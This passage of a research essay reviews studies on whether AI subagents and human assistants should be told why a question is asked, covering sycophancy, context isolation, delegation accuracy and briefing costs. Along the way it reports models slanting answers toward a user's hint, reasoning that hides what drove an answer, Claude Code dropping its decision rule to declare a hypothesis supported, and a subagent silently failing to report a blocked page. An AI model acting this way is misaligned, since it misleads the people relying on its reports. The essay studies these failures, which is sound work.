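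Compulsory questions take up the asker's time. If each of the 100 assistants in Ought's thought experiment asks one question, and the asker spends nine seconds reading and answering each, that uses up the asker's whole 15 minutes. If many of the assistants want to know the same thing, the asker can save most of that time by answering once and sending the reply to everyone. The asker could then include the answer in the next brief.

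## The view that the answerer is better off not knowing the purpose

Some researchers and developers see a reason to keep the purpose from the answerer, who may otherwise lean towards the answer the asker wants. Suppose an organiser tells an assistant, "We'd love to have the dinner in this hall. Can it seat 200?", and the caretaker tells the assistant that they once squeezed in "about 200, I think". An assistant who wants to please may report this as a yes. An assistant who had heard only "How many people can the hall seat for a meal?" would have no particular answer to aim for, and might report the caretaker's doubt along with the number.

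Such a bias can quickly reduce the value of asking. In the earlier example, booking a hall is worth 10 if it is big enough and −20 if it isn't, with equal chances. Suppose the assistant always says yes when the hall is big enough, and also says yes with probability b when it is too small. An organiser who acts on the reply can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × b × 20 = 5 − 10b. The value of asking falls from 5 to 2.5 if the assistant wrongly says yes for a quarter of the halls that are too small, and to zero if they do so for half of them.

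The bias also makes a second opinion less informative. If the organiser and the assistant each misjudge one hall in ten for unrelated reasons, they will both misjudge only one in a hundred. If the assistant adopts the organiser's assumptions, they will both misjudge one in ten, and the assistant's agreement is no evidence that the organiser is right.

### Subquestions in fresh contexts

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the effect of isolating answerers, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now many generations old. They wanted the model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Earlier studies had found that a user's hint could change a model's answer without the reasoning mentioning the hint, so people who checked the reasoning would miss the real cause.

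They compared three methods and illustrated them with the question of whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one continuous text. In the second method, the model writes subquestions and answers them in the same context. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context and combines the answers afterwards, so the copy of the model that estimates the size of a pouch isn't told that the estimate is for fitting a dog inside.

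The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions with each method. To find out how much the model relied on its reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each step and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They turned the results into a score that is higher when later steps matter more. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another test, the user said they thought a particular wrong answer was correct.

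| Measure | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on later steps (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Fresh contexts did best on all three tests of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, and then repeated them instead of fixing them, which probably explains part of the loss. On these figures, fresh contexts would produce more correct answers overall only if more than about 35% of questions came with a wrong suggestion, so a user who cared only about accuracy would usually have done better with ordinary reasoning.

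The advantage also depended on the kind of bias. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues made "A" the correct answer to every worked example, accuracy changed by less than three points under all three methods. Even with fresh contexts, the user's suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. They had expected some bias to survive, because the model could disregard inconvenient answers when it combined them.

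This experiment supports withholding the purpose less strongly than it seems to, because the fresh context hid the original question, the list of possible answers and the user's wrong guess all at once. Hiding the guess clearly helped. The study did not include an answerer who knew about the dog and the pouch but not about the guess, and such an answerer might have been both accurate and unbiased.

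### Whether newer models still favour the wanted answer

Unfaithful reasoning persisted in models after 2023. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) cites a growing body of work in which models often seem to settle on an answer before writing the reasoning to justify it.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, with releases up to autumn 2026, on decisions such as what to call a cat. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, the share of yes answers rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models agree less often when the question ends in "right?". Claude Fable 5, for example, was 32 points less likely to agree with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question. But every model that clearly resisted "right?" agreed at least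 as often when the user had settled on Luna as when the question was neutral. Changing "right?" to "maybe?" also raised agreement in nearly all of these models. Both cat names were good, however, so agreeing with the user was not an error, and a model that does so might still report a seating capacity accurately.

An experiment on data analysis comes closer to a delegated subquestion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed, and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers opposed to immigration had tended to conclude from these data that it reduces support, and those in favour of immigration the opposite.

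The agents, by contrast, changed their methods when the prompt gave them the outlook of an anti-immigration researcher, but their estimates and conclusions stayed about the same. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly moved. Claude Code did this by leaving out the rule for deciding which estimates would count as support. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes two other studies in which explicit prompting made AI analysts inflate their results but a hint about the expected direction had only modest effects.

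This suggests that an organiser can mention the dinner fairly safely, but that saying "I've settled on this hall" is riskier, and saying "find me a reason to book it" is riskiest.

### Fingerprint examiners who contradicted themselves

Experts can also lean towards an answer they expect. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if each had judged the prints without knowing the others' conclusions.

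*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this mistake to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year, without knowing when. A colleague then showed each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Each pair was really one that the same examiner had declared a match in a criminal case about five years earlier. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

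One examiner again called the prints a match. Three now called them a definite non-match, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who had heard no story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The study had a very small sample of five examiners and no comparison group that looked at old prints again without the story, so some of the examiners might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a finding that examiners who see the same prints twice reach a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of the five would change their minds in about one in 2,000 such experiments. The rate could be higher for poor prints, but the story very probably made a difference.

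The story did, however, tell the examiners what the answer supposedly was, which is much more than telling them why somebody wanted the prints compared. Dror's group had also found, in earlier experiments, that emotional background swayed students when the prints were ambiguous but had little effect when they clearly matched or clearly didn't. By the same logic, the organiser's enthusiasm is more likely to sway the answerer when the source is a vague caretaker than when it is a hire page that lists 120 places at round tables.

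Forensic scientists have developed a remedy, sequential unmasking, that delays background information instead of withholding it entirely. The examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features. They then see the suspect's print, and learn other facts about the case later still, if they need them. The early notes stay on record, so anyone can see what the examiner changed after learning more.

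An organiser could do the same by first asking, "What capacities does the owner give, and for which layouts?" Once the list arrives, the organiser explains that the dinner is for 200 donors and asks for advice. The assistant can no longer slant the list to suit the dinner, but can still mention the shortage of crockery. If the assistant left out the seated figures the first time, they now know to go back for them. The drawback is that this takes a second exchange.

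### Reviewers who have not seen the work being done

Although Cognition generally wants its agents to share context, it hides Devin's context from the agent that reviews Devin's code. According to ZenML, this reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a package of proposed changes), and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security vulnerabilities. The reviewer starts with only the changes and has to work out from the code what they do. It can therefore object to something the user requested by mistake, such as an insecure design, which a reviewer who had read the request might have accepted.

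These figures show that the reviewer is useful, but ZenML reports no comparison with a reviewer that was given the history. Cognition's explanation is also partly about context length rather than bias, since a reviewer with a short context avoids the context rot that can affect Devin after hours of work. Cognition's system still uses the purpose, because Devin, which has the user's instructions, filters out reviewer findings that would mean disobeying the user or going beyond the task.

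Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews made with and without the instructions behind a text. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 texts (code, documents and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. In a fresh session, the model scored 28.6% when given only the text and 23.8% when also given the instructions. In the session that had produced the text, it scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work once and 21.7% when it reviewed it a second time.

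Only the lead over the second review in the same session was statistically reliable. Song originally reported reliable leads over all three alternatives, but later found that two of them came from a single run. The difference between reviewers with and without the instructions, which matters most here, could still be due to chance. Knowing the purpose should help most with errors about whether something would work in its intended setting. The original session found 18% of these errors, the reviewer with only the text found 13%, and the reviewer with the instructions found 9%. Song did not test these differences, and they support neither side.

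Giving a 2nd copy of a model a fresh context does not make it fully independent of the first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from related models. If Devin is wrong about how a piece of software works, a reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistake, regardless of what information Cognition withholds from it.

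### Success criteria without the hoped-for answer

An asker can tell the answerer what a good answer must contain without revealing which answer they want. For example, an organiser asking whether a hall is big enough can specify that guests will be seated at round tables. Adding "We want to book this hall" doesn't clarify the criterion, and it encourages the answerer to say yes. Askers can often share their purpose without revealing a preference too, as in "We're choosing a venue for a dinner."

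*Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents, applies this idea to checking. The checker receives only one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement that the finished work has to meet, because a checker that sees the whole history of the work is easily anchored by the same assumptions.

This answers most of the evidence for keeping the purpose from answerers. The user's wrong guess, the story about Madrid and "I've settled on Luna" all pointed to a particular answer, and an asker can leave such things out while still explaining the task. A criterion may even protect against bias. Claude Code reached its slanted conclusions by dropping its decision rule, so an asker who sets the rule beforehand and requires the answerer to report the result of applying it should at least notice if the answerer drops it.

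### When the criteria give the answer away

The separation fails when the criterion reveals what the asker hopes to hear. "Does the hall seat at least 200?" includes the number that would make the organiser happy. So does the message about the donors' dinner, which includes the number of guests and the question of whether the hall would do. An answerer who is good at inferring people's purposes, as Clark's merchants were, can probably infer their hopes too.

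The organiser can ask how many people the hall seats without mentioning the 200 guests, then compare the two numbers. The assistant then has no reason to round the figure up. But an assistant who doesn't know about the 200 guests may not think to mention that the owner rents out a marquee. The organiser may also be more biased than the assistant, because they want the hall, so they would do well to decide what figure they need before they see the reply.

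Sometimes the question makes no sense without the revealing detail. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions that people put to chatbots, discusses patients who ask about a specific treatment for their condition. They have to name the treatment, but the name also suggests what they would like to hear. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who recommends asking for the benefits and drawbacks of something, because the model then can't predict the answer the user wants. A patient could instead ask which treatments suit the condition, though the reply might not cover the one their doctor has offered.

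The asker can also name several candidates without saying which one they prefer. In Parikh's tests, models said yes to a neutral question about one option 48% of the time, and 31% of the time when the question named both options. The rate fell partly because models more often said no to both, which would not help someone who had to choose. Asking for the seated capacity of three halls avoids that problem, since each hall has a figure to report.

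A delegator cannot hide the wanted result from someone whose task is to produce it. An assistant asked to find a hall for 200 diners knows what the organiser wants, and has an incentive to decide that the next hall is good enough. The organiser can still ask someone who doesn't know how many people are coming to phone the owner and find out how many the hall seats for a meal.

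## How often purpose is lost, and how much context restores it

Whether an asker should explain the purpose of a subquestion depends on how often the answer would be true but useless without the explanation. If that happens one time in a thousand, the asker can leave the explanation out and accept the waste, but if it happens one time in five, even a slow and clumsy brief is probably worth writing. Several experiments with AI agents are relevant, although each measured something slightly different.

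### What delegation cost on simple questions

In November 2026, Stojanovska and colleagues published a test of delegation. They gave four models lists of facts to look up: the release years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. These questions should have been easy to divide because no item depended on another.

In one setup, a single agent searched the web for every item. In two others, an orchestrator without web access sent items to subagents, which ran the same model in fresh contexts and returned only their final answers. The orchestrator had to send out every item under forced delegation, but under optional delegation it could answer from memory when it thought it knew the answer, which it did for 21% of items. Some lists covered facts from before the models' training ended, and others covered facts too recent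 for the models to have learned. The table shows average accuracy across all models and datasets.

| Setup | Older facts | Facts newer than the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent without web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Orchestrator, optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Orchestrator, forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference on the older facts but reduced accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points on the newer ones. The subagents had the same search tools as the single agent, so the extra errors presumably came from dividing the work.

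The effect of forced delegation varied widely between models. Qwen, generally the least accurate of the four, did better with it in six of its eight comparisons, once by 25 points. GPT-5, the most accurate on its own, lost the most, falling from 0.89 to 0.35 on recent growth rates. That fall probably had little to do with purpose, because a country's growth rate is the same regardless of why someone asks for it. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. When Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report pages they couldn't open, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose only to 0.44. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

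Delegation can also improve results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 as an orchestrator with the same model working alone on the same budget. The orchestrator did better on three of four tasks. On one of these, writing long surveys of research papers, it scored 40.5 and the single agent scored 31.3. The orchestrator's subagents came from a pool of six models, so some of the gain may have come from their different strengths. Accuracy therefore doesn't always drop when an orchestrator divides a task. An overall accuracy figure also can't show how much purpose was lost in delegation, so the briefs themselves are more informative.

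### Briefs that contained a wrong assumption

In Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, the average loss was largest for books. On recent titles, the four models averaged 0.84 as single agents, 0.67 with forced delegation and 0.62 with optional delegation. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, asked a subagent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent replied 2015, which is correct for the song.

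Like the "yes" about the hall, that answer is true but useless. The organiser's assistant had too little information, whereas GPT-5's subagent had a false detail. A longer brief can therefore do more harm than a shorter one. If the orchestrator had asked only for the release year of "The Night We Met", the subagent could still have found the novel, but naming a song and a band ruled it out.

The orchestrator was also guessing that the titles were books. Stojanovska and colleagues counted "book" and "novel" as details that orchestrators had added, so the user's prompt apparently didn't say what the titles were. But the orchestrator could see all five titles, which might have suggested books, while the subagent saw only one.

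These guesses were usually right when the orchestrator recognised the title and usually wrong when it didn't. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older titles but only 6% of the time for recent ones. As a single agent, it was right for about 63% of recent titles. A single agent is also more likely to recover from a wrong guess, since it can compare the guess with its own search results. In one case, GPT-5 told a subagent that *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, was a film. The subagent found evidence of the novel three times but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that answer.

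All four models date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable. A newer model would probably recognise *The Night We Met*, but it would have the same problem with a novel published after its training ended. It might be better at noticing that it was guessing.

Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would not be a good solution. In one test, an orchestrator added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. The instructions told orchestrators to make every subproblem self-contained, which may have encouraged them to supply details they didn't know. Anyone who tries to put everything an answerer needs into the subquestion runs this risk. An orchestrator that wrote "This is one of five titles on a list, and I don't know what kind of work it is" would have given the subagent less detail but a better chance of finding the novel.

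Stating the purpose may help an answerer notice a mistake elsewhere in the brief. In an example from *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator had to find out how many figures in a set of the twelve Chinese zodiac animals, exhibited at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in 2015, had a visible hand. In its first brief to a subagent, it included catalogue numbers that it had remembered wrongly. The brief also described the exhibition and explained what to count, so the subagent could tell that the numbers belonged to unrelated works and reported this. The orchestrator warned against using them in its next brief, and the system reached the correct answer, 11, after ten attempts. If the first brief had only asked for the number of hands in those catalogue entries, the subagent would have had less reason to object. The system's developers chose this case to show it working well,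 so the case doesn't show how often stating the purpose helps.

Newer models also distort what they pass on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. When agents delegated a subtask, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions such as price ceilings and approval requirements. An agent delegating a question about a hall, for example, could leave out the trustees' limit on the hire charge. Agents also asked others to analyse documents that only the requester had. Some recipients pointed this out, while others worked from the assumptions in the request without mentioning the missing documents. The paper gives no rates for these failures. Its agents also acted for different people and organisations, so some had reasons to withhold information, unlike an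 orchestrator's own subagents.

### How much context helped

Ruan and colleagues also tested how much context to send. In their system, the orchestrator gives every subagent an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model to run on. They ran three versions of the system on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. In the first, subagents received no context. In the second, they received everything the orchestrator had, as Yan recommended in 2025. In the third, they received only what the orchestrator selected as relevant.

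Ruan and colleagues report average scores of 86% without context, 84% with full context and 96% with selected context. These averages don't follow from their scores for GAIA's three levels of difficulty. With 50 tasks in total, percentages such as 89.47 and 81.48 are possible only if 19 tasks were at the first level, 27 at the second and 4 at the third, so the number solved at each level can be calculated.

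| Context sent | Level 1 (of 19) | Level 2 (of 27) | Level 3 (of 4) | Total solved | Recalculated average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 86% |
| Everything | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 84% |
| Selected | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 | 92% | 96% |

Selected context solved four more tasks than either alternative, which is weak evidence that it is better. The evidence is strongest if selected context solved every task that the other version solved, plus four more. Even then, if the choice of context made no difference, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favour either version, and all four would favour the same version one time in eight. The evidence is weaker still if the other version solved some tasks that selected context missed.

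The system's results on the full set of 165 GAIA tasks are another reason for caution. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 89% of tasks at the first level, 80% at the second and 62% at the third. At those rates, it would have solved about 41 of these 50 tasks, one fewer than the versions with no context or full context. The sample may have been easy, but the gap could also come from ordinary variation between runs, which would then be about as large as the difference between the three versions. The sample also included only four of the hardest tasks, where context might matter most, and every version solved three of them.

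Even a much larger experiment of this kind would not show what happens when a subagent lacks the purpose, because every subagent received an instruction, which Ruan and colleagues define as containing the current objective and the success criteria. Their GAIA prompt for subagents also has a section for the original question. They write that subagents in the first version received only an instruction, but also that all three versions used the same prompt. If the second statement is right, even the subagents "without context" could read the original question.

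The comparison varied the history of the task, such as the findings of earlier subagents. In the zodiac example, one subagent ran out of time after noticing that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. The orchestrator passed this on to the next subagent, which would otherwise have had to rediscover it. The equivalent in the hall example would be assistants who all knew to look for a seated capacity and differed only in whether they had seen the earlier correspondence. The comparison is therefore relevant to Yan's advice to share the full history, and it slightly supports sharing a selection instead.

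In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) found a much larger effect from adding information to a question. They removed the answers from background passages related to existing test questions, then had a language model use the passages to rewrite the questions more clearly. On chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% with the original questions to 37.2% with the rewritten ones. Across 19 models and all the datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 13 percentage points. Putting the background in front of the original question gave no consistent improvement.

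This is weaker evidence than it looks that a well-written subquestion can carry what the answerer needs, because the model that rewrote the questions had also seen the correct answers. For example, it changed "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sulfide used in?" to a question asking which part of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers generally operate in. The background passage doesn't mention the spectrum, so the model very probably got the idea from the correct answer. Majurski and Matuszek told the model not to reveal the answer, and had another model discard questions that gave more of it away, but a rewritten question can pass that check and still narrow down the kind of answer required.

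In this example, the rewriting added a success criterion by requiring the reply to name part of the spectrum. Such criteria may well account for some of the improvement, so the study is encouraging about adding criteria as well as facts. But the rewriter already knew which distinction to mention, like someone who corrects the organiser's question knowing that Callington seats 120 at round tables. The organiser doesn't have that knowledge when writing the question.

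On Humanity's Last Exam and the newest datasets, the rewritten questions did not consistently beat the original questions with the background attached. The benefit of rewriting also disappeared when Majurski and Matuszek told the answering model to rewrite each question before answering it. They conclude that rewriting and answering have to be separate steps. Another explanation may be that the answering model lacked the information to improve the question, since it presumably wasn't given the correct answer.

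### Whether failure counts give a rate

Another approach is to collect records of failed tasks and count the causes. The best-known study of this kind, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), sorted the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 categories. Five of these could include cases where the purpose was lost. The rates below come from the latest version of the study and differ from those in earlier versions.

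| Category | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent disobeyed the task specification | 11.8% |
| Work drifted away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent didn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent lost the history of the conversation | 2.8% |
| An agent withheld information from another | 0.85% |

The last row may understate how often purpose is lost. An orchestrator that sends "Does the hall hold 200 people?" hasn't obviously withheld anything, so someone labelling the record might choose another category or see no failure. If every failure in the five categories involved a lost purpose, the total would be about 30%. The true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to that figure, or higher if some cases are in the other nine categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because its causes can interact,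 which would suit a case where an orchestrator left out the purpose and the subagent didn't ask about it.

The 14 percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures that Cemri and colleagues identified, not rates of task failure. A system that failed once in a thousand runs could have the same percentages as one that failed in half of its runs. The systems in the study used models from the GPT-4 era, and a language model assigned the labels.

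Gao and colleagues assessed delegation more directly by building eight tasks in which the orchestrator could not use tools or solve the problem itself. A language model scored how well the orchestrator divided each task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining the results consistently scored lowest, which suggests that orchestrators had more trouble using the answers they received than handing out the questions, at least by these scores.

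The scoring instructions for those standards require a specific role, a suitable model and a subtask that is concrete, bounded and actionable. They don't cover whether the subagent knew the purpose. "Check the owner's website and report whether the hall holds 200 people" meets all three subtask requirements, so an orchestrator could score highly for the brief that misled the organiser's assistant.

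One of their tasks, a treasure hunt, does show how a subagent can follow its instructions without helping. The orchestrator stays at a base and creates scouts, which find keys and open chests, and carriers, which bring the chests back. Only chests that reach the base count towards the score. A scout that opens a chest has done its job, but its work is wasted if no carrier collects the chest. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, brought back only about 10% of the treasure by value. However, the score doesn't separate such wasted work from trouble finding keys or moving around the map.

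Gao and colleagues also found that orchestrators improved when they received notes from earlier runs. The notes covered general ways of organising the work, practical tips, and the strengths and weaknesses of each subagent model. The average score on four tasks fell by 2.5 points without the notes on the models, 1.8 without the tips and 1.2 without the ways of organising. The differences are small, but they suggest that some of the useful context should go to the one asking the question. An organiser who knows that an assistant takes every question literally will word the question about the hall more carefully.

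### An experiment that would separate facts, purpose and success criteria

None of these studies varies only whether the answerer is told the purpose of a subquestion. Stojanovska and colleagues compared delegation with no delegation, Ruan and colleagues varied the history, and Majurski and Matuszek changed the question with the help of the correct answer. To find out how much each kind of context helps, researchers would have to send each subquestion in four versions. For the hall at Callington, which holds 225 people standing and 120 at round tables, the versions could look like this.

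| Version | What the assistant receives | How a true reply could still fail the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Does the hall hold 200 people?" | "Yes", based on the standing capacity |
| With facts | The same question and the owner's list of capacities | "Yes, it holds 225" |
| With purpose | The same question and "We want to hold a dinner there" | "Yes, for a standing buffet" |
| With success criteria | The same question and "Count only places at tables, and give the number" | "No, 120 at round tables", without mentioning a marquee the owner rents out |

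Subagents running the same model in fresh contexts would answer each version several times, with the same search tools. The additions should be about the same length, so that a difference between versions doesn't just reflect how much the subagent had to read. In the main test, subagents would not be able to ask clarifying questions, because one reply from the asker could supply what a version left out.

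Researchers would have to check both whether each reply correctly answers the subquestion as written and whether an asker who relied on it would make the right decision about the larger task. The share of correct replies that fail the second check is the rate of correct but useless answers. The drop in that rate from the bare version to each of the others would show how much adding facts, purpose or success criteria helped.

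The choice of subquestions would strongly affect the result. The problem would look common in a set of ambiguous subquestions like the hall question, and non-existent in a set of multiplications. To estimate how often purpose is lost in practice, researchers should take a random sample of subquestions from the records of working systems. Some that seem ambiguous would turn out to be harmless, just as the hall question is harmless in Lancaster, where 250 people can dine. To compare the four versions, researchers could add a second sample of subquestions with more than one true answer, only some of which would serve the asker.

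They would also have to decide who writes the additions. An expert who knew the right answer would mention exactly the distinction that mattered, so the version with success criteria would win almost automatically. The criteria should come from someone who knows the larger task but hasn't seen the answer and knows no more about the subject than a typical asker. For the hall, such a person might ask only for a yes or no, which would not prevent the mistake.

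A fair test would need many more than 50 tasks. Suppose 84% of replies are useful in one version and 92% in another, the same difference as in the recalculated GAIA results. If each version had its own subquestions, researchers would need about 260 per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Using the same subquestions in every version would normally reduce that number.

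The results would help decide between the four views. If criteria written by ordinary askers work as well as a stated purpose, there is little reason to explain the dinner. If purpose works better, that is probably because askers often don't know what to specify. If neither helps much, the researchers could add a version with the full history to see whether it contains the missing information. They could also add "We'd love to use this hall" to the purpose in half of the cases, to measure whether knowing the hoped-for answer makes subagents more likely to give it.

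A second round could have orchestrators write the additions. In the first round, people would have checked that every statement was correct, but an orchestrator may guess, as GPT-5 did about the song. If stating the purpose helps when people write it but not when orchestrators do, the remedy is to train orchestrators to write better briefs, or at least to say when they are guessing.

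## Whether writing the purpose down costs as much as dividing the work saves

Stating the purpose also takes time, and an asker who had to explain everything might as well do the work alone. Dividing work creates overhead, meaning the extra writing, reading, checking and re-asking that would not exist if one person did it all. Delegating a subquestion pays when

work saved > writing the brief + reading it + checking the answer + (chance of asking again × cost of asking again)

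Suppose the organiser has six halls to look into, and each takes 30 minutes of reading websites and telephoning. Working alone, the organiser needs three hours. With six assistants, the organiser writes one message about the dinner in 2 minutes, and each assistant reads it in 15 seconds. Checking each reply takes 3 minutes. One reply in four is unclear and takes another 4 minutes to sort out, which averages 1 minute per hall. Delegating all six halls therefore adds about 28 minutes of work.

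Whether delegating is worthwhile depends on what the organiser wants to save. If the assistants are no faster than the organiser, the total work rises from 180 minutes to about 208. But the organiser spends only 26 of those minutes and has all the answers within an hour. If each hall took only three minutes to look up, the organiser could finish alone in 18 minutes, so delegating would take more of their own time than it saved.

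Leaving out the purpose can increase the overhead. A message that didn't mention the dinner might take a minute less to write, but if half the replies were then unclear, the organiser would spend 12 minutes asking again instead of 6. They would also lose more from any useless answers they failed to notice.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind apply similar reasoning to AI agents. They count negotiation, drawing up a contract, verification and the delegator's own reasoning as overhead. This overhead creates what they call a complexity floor, below which tasks are short, predictable and unimportant enough that an agent should do them itself.

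*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how thoroughly to check the result. It assumes that each extra bit of checking takes more effort than the last. Under this assumption, a slight change in the worker's or the system's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from doing the task to delegating it, with or without checks.

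### The cost down a tree

Stating purposes takes more words as the number of questions grows and as each answerer is given more levels of purpose. Suppose every question in a tree leads to three subquestions, down to four levels below the root, which makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 delegations. If explaining what one answer is for takes 50 words, the answerers receive the following number of words.

| Purposes sent | Level 1 (3 answerers) | Level 2 (9) | Level 3 (27) | Level 4 (81) | Total |
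|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the immediate purpose | 150 | 450 | 1,350 | 4,050 | 6,000 |
| The last two levels | 150 | 900 | 2,700 | 8,100 | 11,850 |
| Every purpose above | 150 | 900 | 4,050 | 16,200 | 21,300 |

Two-thirds of the answerers are at the bottom of the tree, so most of the text goes to them. Sending each answerer two levels of purpose, as the US Army does, takes less than twice as much text as sending one, however deep the tree is. Sending every purpose above takes about 3.5 times as much text as sending one in this tree, and about 9.5 times as much in a tree with ten levels.

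These totals are less alarming when divided among the answerers. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, someone at the bottom reads all four purposes in 50 seconds, about 6% of the 15 minutes that each assistant has in Ought's thought experiment. Writing takes longer. At 40 words a minute, an asker with three subquestions needs almost 4 minutes, a quarter of the time available, to write 150 words about their purposes. Askers can copy the purposes from higher levels, so together they have to compose only 6,000 words under any of the three policies.

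For AI models, the text itself is cheap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) uses list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $20 per million tokens written and $4 per million read. At those prices, and assuming four tokens for every three words, composing the 6,000 words would cost 16 cents, and having the answerers read all 21,300 would cost 11 cents. In one of Jain's studies, the model completed small coding tasks for about 14 cents each, so 120 of them would cost about $16. Stating every purpose would add less than 2% to that. The true figure would be higher, because a model may spend many more tokens working out what to write. The percentage would also be higher if the subquestions were easier than those coding tasks.

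### What a shared document saves

Askers could record each purpose once in a shared document instead of repeating the higher purposes in every brief. In this tree, the document would contain 120 purposes in 6,000 words. It would save askers from writing 15,300 words if they would otherwise have restated every purpose above each subquestion in their own words.

Keeping the purposes in a document for answerers to consult doesn't save any reading. An answerer who looks up only the purposes on their own branch reads the same words as before, so the total is still 21,300 words. If all 120 answerers read the whole document, they would read 720,000 words in total. Each would need 25 minutes, which is longer than Ought's assistants have for the entire job. Even a 300-word summary of the root question would add up to 36,000 words of reading, more than the 21,300 needed to give everyone all the purposes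 on their branch.

Caching makes this repeated reading much cheaper for AI models. At Jain's prices, having 120 agents read the whole 6,000-word document would cost about $3.84 without caching, or about 19 cents with it, plus a few cents to store the processed text. But the document would still take up space in each agent's context, and most of it would be irrelevant to that agent.

Software developers already use shared documents of this kind, often a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using four models from 2025, with no such file, with one written by a language model, and with one written by the project's developers. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the agents followed the instructions in the files but did not succeed more often, and the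 files raised the cost of running the models by roughly 20%. Part of the increase came from changes in what the agents did, so a document can cost more than its length suggests.

This result may not apply to a document about purposes. A file that describes how a codebase is organised may repeat what an agent could find by searching the code, but an agent can't find the reason for the organiser's question on a hall's website. The result still shows that agents can read and obey shared background without doing better work.

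Garg, who instructs his own coding agents through such a file, treats every extra line in it as a burden on every session, so he added only four short rules after a session went wrong. When he later found that subagents didn't inherit the orchestrator's specialised instructions, he had the orchestrator direct each subagent to the relevant file instead of pasting in the text. If he thinks a reasonably competent orchestrator would decide correctly given one missing fact, he writes down only that fact. By that test, "The hall is for a seated dinner" is a better addition than a procedure for checking capacities.

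### Ought's trials with people

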